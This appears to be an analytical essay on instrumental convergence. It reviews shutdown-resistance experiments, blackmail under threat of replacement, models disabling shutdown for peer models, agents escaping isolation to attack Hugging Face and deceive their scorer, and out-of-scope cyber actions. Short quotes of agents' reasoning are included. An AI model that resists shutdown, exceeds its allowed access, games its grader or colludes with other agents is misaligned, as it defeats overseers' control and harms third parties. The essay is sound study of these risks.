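In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapted another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argued that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that she must keep the goal to get one.

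The paper's answer to this kind of objection is that Marian can fail to paint the wall only after she has stopped wanting to. The critic responded that she is irrational because she neglects a necessary means to her goal, whether or not she still has the goal when she fails. The critic is right about expected utility maximisers. Marian's present utility function ranks a future with a blue wall above one without it, so pressing the button has higher expected utility than not pressing it, if pressing it has few downsides.

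The disagreement is about whether having a goal involves caring now about what happens after one has lost it. Another commenter argued that an agent has reason to protect its present goal if it values every future moment by that goal. If it instead values each moment by whatever goal it will have then, it would want to switch at once to very easy goals. A co-author answered that the argument assumes neither way of valuing the future, because an agent that abandons its goal may satisfy no goal and still leave none unsatisfied.

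The same co-author accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might well have preferences of the first kind. But those preferences would have to come from how people build AI, because rationality alone doesn't guarantee them. The paper removes one reason for expecting *every* rational agent to keep its goals, but its argument is not a prediction that AI systems will abandon theirs. It remains reasonable to expect agents that judge the future by their present goals to keep those goals.

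Whether such agents preserve their goals depends on how far ahead they plan. An agent that considers only its next action has no reason to care which goal it will have afterwards, while one that plans two steps ahead usually does. One commenter gave an exception: an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone and is about to gather materials. During the first step, it could drop the condition about killing if no action in the second step would produce more paperclips by killing someone. An agent that planned further ahead might foresee a later chance to make more paperclips by killing someone, and would then have reason to keep its whole goal.

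## Resource acquisition and shutdown resistance in tested AI systems

Language models now work as agents that run commands on computers, so researchers can observe whether they resist shutdown or seek access that nobody gave them. Such behaviour supports instrumental convergence only if it serves some other goal, and it is weaker evidence if the prompt invites it. It supports the prediction that instrumental convergence strengthens with capability only if more capable systems do it more often in the same set-up.

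### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade then told each model to "allow yourself to be shut down", three models, all from OpenAI's reasoning series, still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

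Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looks for the cause in a similar environment. The model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The warning came with the third problem, so a model that accepted shutdown could not submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

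| Condition | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| No special instruction, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions. The first figure is low partly because Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In many of the other runs, Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save its work.

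The last condition is the most informative because a model that resisted only to finish its task would have no reason to resist once the task was done, while a model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason as before. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. Its resistance was therefore probably instrumental to a goal that the user had set.

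Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to instructions that didn't make clear whether the maths or the shutdown came first. Gemini's reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the much smaller number with it. If a model resists shutdown on that assumption, it may be trying to do what the tester wants.

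Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs doesn't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted once in every 1,000 runs on average would have a 37 per cent chance of complying in all 1,000. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance could return in a modified environment and that its results are consistent with a mild preference for survival.

### Palisade's answer

In a larger follow-up study by Palisade, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They confirmed that the strength and clarity of the instruction made a difference, but some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs even when explicitly told not to. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the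 user's message.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter shutdown instructions reduced resistance in most cases, but that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent. In one prompt, Palisade told models that allowing shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction". Palisade concluded that neither ambiguity nor a survival drive could be the whole explanation.

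When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts, so some of the disagreement comes from wording. But Google DeepMind tested only three models, and Grok 4 wasn't one of them. Unclear instructions are a good explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior but a poor one for Grok 4's, because an instruction that outranks every other should leave little doubt about which comes first.

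Capability doesn't seem to explain why the thirteen models behaved differently on the same kind of task. Among the leading models of early 2025, o3 kept sabotaging the shutdown after Palisade told it not to, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped. Developers' training methods probably explain more of this difference than general ability does.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments establish the first claim but give little support to the second, because a model that disables a script to finish a maths quiz might still accept shutdown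 when people have a serious reason for it.

### One task or many

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, a critic argued that they show instrumental convergence. According to the critic, the model can identify that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but it currently gives priority to explicit instructions. Developers can add an instruction against each unwanted behaviour, but the critic doubted that they could cover them all. For example, an instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

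A co-author replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the particular task the model is doing. In the general kind, training has made the model preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following fully explained the results, although the results didn't rule out the general kind.

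The critic answered that the narrow kind is all the theory needs. A goal is convergent because the same reasoning applies to many tasks, and an AI that thinks harder will notice more tasks where it applies. This fits Bostrom's definition, which requires no survival drive. But the prediction about capability also requires this reasoning to outweigh a model's other reasons more often as the model improves. In Google DeepMind's experiment, one clear sentence outweighed it every time. The critic expects this to change as developers train models on longer tasks, but the experiment can't test that because it doesn't vary the length of training tasks.

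### Replacement and loyalty

*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* recounts that in Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, some models chose to blackmail someone or let someone die, explicitly reasoning that this would prevent their own shutdown or replacement. Sometimes the threat of replacement alone led to blackmail, and explicit safety warnings in the prompt didn't reliably prevent it.

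These models had a goal to protect in at least some of the scenarios, so their behaviour could be instrumental. The cases where the model faced only a threat of replacement are harder to interpret. The model may have valued survival for its own sake, or it may have expected a successor to do its work differently. It may also have been continuing a familiar story in which a threatened AI turns on the people who want to replace it. Gemini 2.5 Pro calmly accepted being wiped and replaced, so the threat doesn't always lead to resistance.

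Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had a history of friendly interaction. Gemini 3 Pro behaved the most extremely overall, showing all four kinds of misconduct the researchers looked for.

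The same article cites work by a Google DeepMind team that found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once prompts stopped stressing the goal's importance. Companies' real prompts almost never used such language. Song, a researcher on the experiments with other models, replied that her team's prompts hadn't used it either.

Her answer makes it less likely that the prompts pushed the models into resisting, but the result is also weaker evidence of instrumental convergence, because saving another model doesn't obviously help with the assigned task, and the role of friendly history looks more like loyalty learned from human writing. The result is also poor evidence about whether the rate rises with capability, since Flash's rate of 99.7 per cent leaves almost no room for a more capable model to score higher.

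### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of AI agents seeking unauthorized access occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

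METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that would score their work. They could already produce the data that was supposed to prove success, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for using the wrong method. In fact, OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check.

An AI system classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classification closely.

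| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Two thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials, which are resources in Bostrom's sense. Nearly all of these agents also had a more specific use for the resources, so their pursuit was largely instrumental. Agents with many different target programs also converged on the same intermediate goals. But they were all trying to get a passing mark from the same kind of scorer, so they resembled chess engines that all aim for checkmate more than agents with unrelated final goals.

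The agents' interest in the scorer resembles the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, which overwrites its record of victories. A system that has learned to pursue high scores has a similar reason to deceive whatever assigns them.

The instructions explicitly told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and a few limited what they did or refused to take part. One that went ahead reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

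ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be attacked in the specified way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had such a task. In the last section, an attempt to gain power was worthwhile if s > w + c, where s is its chance of success, w is what the agent can expect without it, and c is its cost. Greater capability raises s. On a task that is merely hard, it also raises w, because the agent is more likely to succeed honestly, but on an impossible task w stays close to zero. If agents reason this way, capability should increase cheating most on tasks that have no honest solution.

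Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact before the attack quickly joined it. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The agents' decisions to join were not independent, so a single successful idea could redirect the whole group.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

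Some agents acted against self-preservation by volunteering for experiments that could crash or end their runs, to gather information for the others. One agent had a very large budget left but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent decided against an experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

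This behaviour is evidence against survival as a final goal. It fits the view that an agent values survival only for what it makes possible, since an agent that can no longer pass has little reason to keep running. But this doesn't explain why it would end its run to help others, which did nothing for its own score. METR found that many agents wanted to help their "peers", so their aims went beyond the tasks OpenAI had given them.

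METR found no case of an agent trying to alert a human, and only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans. The agents directed their deception mostly at the scorer and automatic security checks. They don't appear to have had a long-term plan against people, although METR can't exclude one. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack.

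About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and about 5 per cent were copies of Sol. METR doesn't report what share of each model's agents joined the attack, and it didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The incident shows what large numbers of capable agents can do together, but it doesn't establish whether such behaviour changes with capability.

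### Tests connected to the internet

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in its own cyber tests in the summer of 2026. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tests covered seven models, so the other five took no out-of-scope actions in the remaining 44 runs. The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

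AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not. OpenAI notes that the instructions didn't explain how agents could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. Sol took its two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack, so these actions also served the assigned task.

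Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four other incidents in which Claude's instructions falsely stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent that believes its targets are imaginary may attack real ones without being willing to harm real people. These incidents are therefore poor evidence about what the model wants, though they reveal a danger in how people test AI.

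AISI has also measured cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of tests. All cheating is instrumental by this definition, so a cheating rate doesn't show whether a model has goals of its own.

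### Three explanations

Three explanations other than a survival drive could account for shutdown resistance. Training may have rewarded models for finishing tasks, so they try to remove obstacles. Models may be imitating stories about AI, or they may misunderstand what people want. These explanations imply different results in the shutdown experiments.

| Explanation | Shutdown after the task | Shutdown given clear priority | Threat of a wipe and replacement |
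|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is a final goal | Resists | May resist | Resists more |
| Training rewarded finishing tasks | Complies | May resist | Little change |
| Instructions were unclear | Complies | Complies | Little change |
| The model imitates stories | Depends on the scene | Depends on the scene | Resists more |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied in all three cases, as the third explanation predicts. Grok 4's behavior is better explained by reward for finishing tasks, since it kept resisting after Palisade gave shutdown clear priority. That explanation also fits the Hugging Face attack, where the agents understood the rules and broke them to get a passing score. Imitation is most plausible as an explanation when models protect a friend or resort to blackmail.

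Reward for finishing tasks isn't really an alternative explanation to instrumental convergence, because training supplies the final goal and resisting shutdown is a means to it. Imitation and misunderstanding are alternative explanations, since neither requires the model to recognize that survival or access would help it achieve a goal.

The explanations also imply different trends as models become more capable. If models resist because they misunderstand instructions, resistance should become rarer as their understanding improves. If they resist because they are imitating, there is no clear reason to expect resistance to become more or less common. If training rewards results and doesn't penalise forbidden means, more capable models should find more of those means and use them more often. Developers can weaken that effect by penalising forbidden actions, but only to the extent that they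 can still detect them as models improve.

### Ability and inclination

A model may gain access to more resources because it is better at getting them or because it tries more often. The two combine as

rate of success = rate of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds.

In September 2026, AISI compared OpenAI models in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessors. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

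This is the closest thing to a test of capability with the set-up held fixed, but the frequency of attacks alone can't distinguish a model's ability to attack from its inclination to do so. The table uses invented figures to show two ways a newer model could complete four times as many attacks as an older one.

| What differs | Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Runs with a completed attack |
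|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ability | Older | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Only ability | Newer | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Only inclination | Older | 8% | 75% | 6% |
| Only inclination | Newer | 32% | 75% | 24% |

Counting attempts would help, but it wouldn't fully separate the two. An agent that compares s with w + c will try more often once it expects to succeed, even if its goals and its respect for rules haven't changed. This is how instrumental convergence is supposed to strengthen with capability. Strictly speaking, a model's inclination has changed only if it tries more or less often when its chance of success and its alternatives are the same as before.

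Evidence from ordinary work suggests the opposite. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, reviewers flagged 34 serious cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 cases per 10,000 tasks. However, they flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Astra's serious cases included using a credential to read private messages and giving an automated process every available permission.

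By contrast, OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

| Comparison | Setting | Change in the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Coding tasks | More actions beyond the user's intent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal coding tasks | Fewer serious cases, but more searching for credentials |
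| Earlier OpenAI models and GPT-6 Astra | AISI's simulations | More frequent unsanctioned attacks |

A newer model can behave better than an older one in everyday work but worse in a simulated cyber test. Socket reasonably concludes that Astra's good results in coding don't show that it will stay within its limits everywhere.

None of these comparisons varies capability alone. OpenAI says it changed both the data and the grading in Astra's training to improve its alignment, so Astra and Sol differ in training as well as ability. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing a single model with different amounts of computing power per task. AISI has found that more computing power per task raises an agent's measured capability, and the model's training stays the same. If the same model attempted more out-of-scope actions with more computing power, on tasks with and without an honest solution,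 the increase would come from capability.
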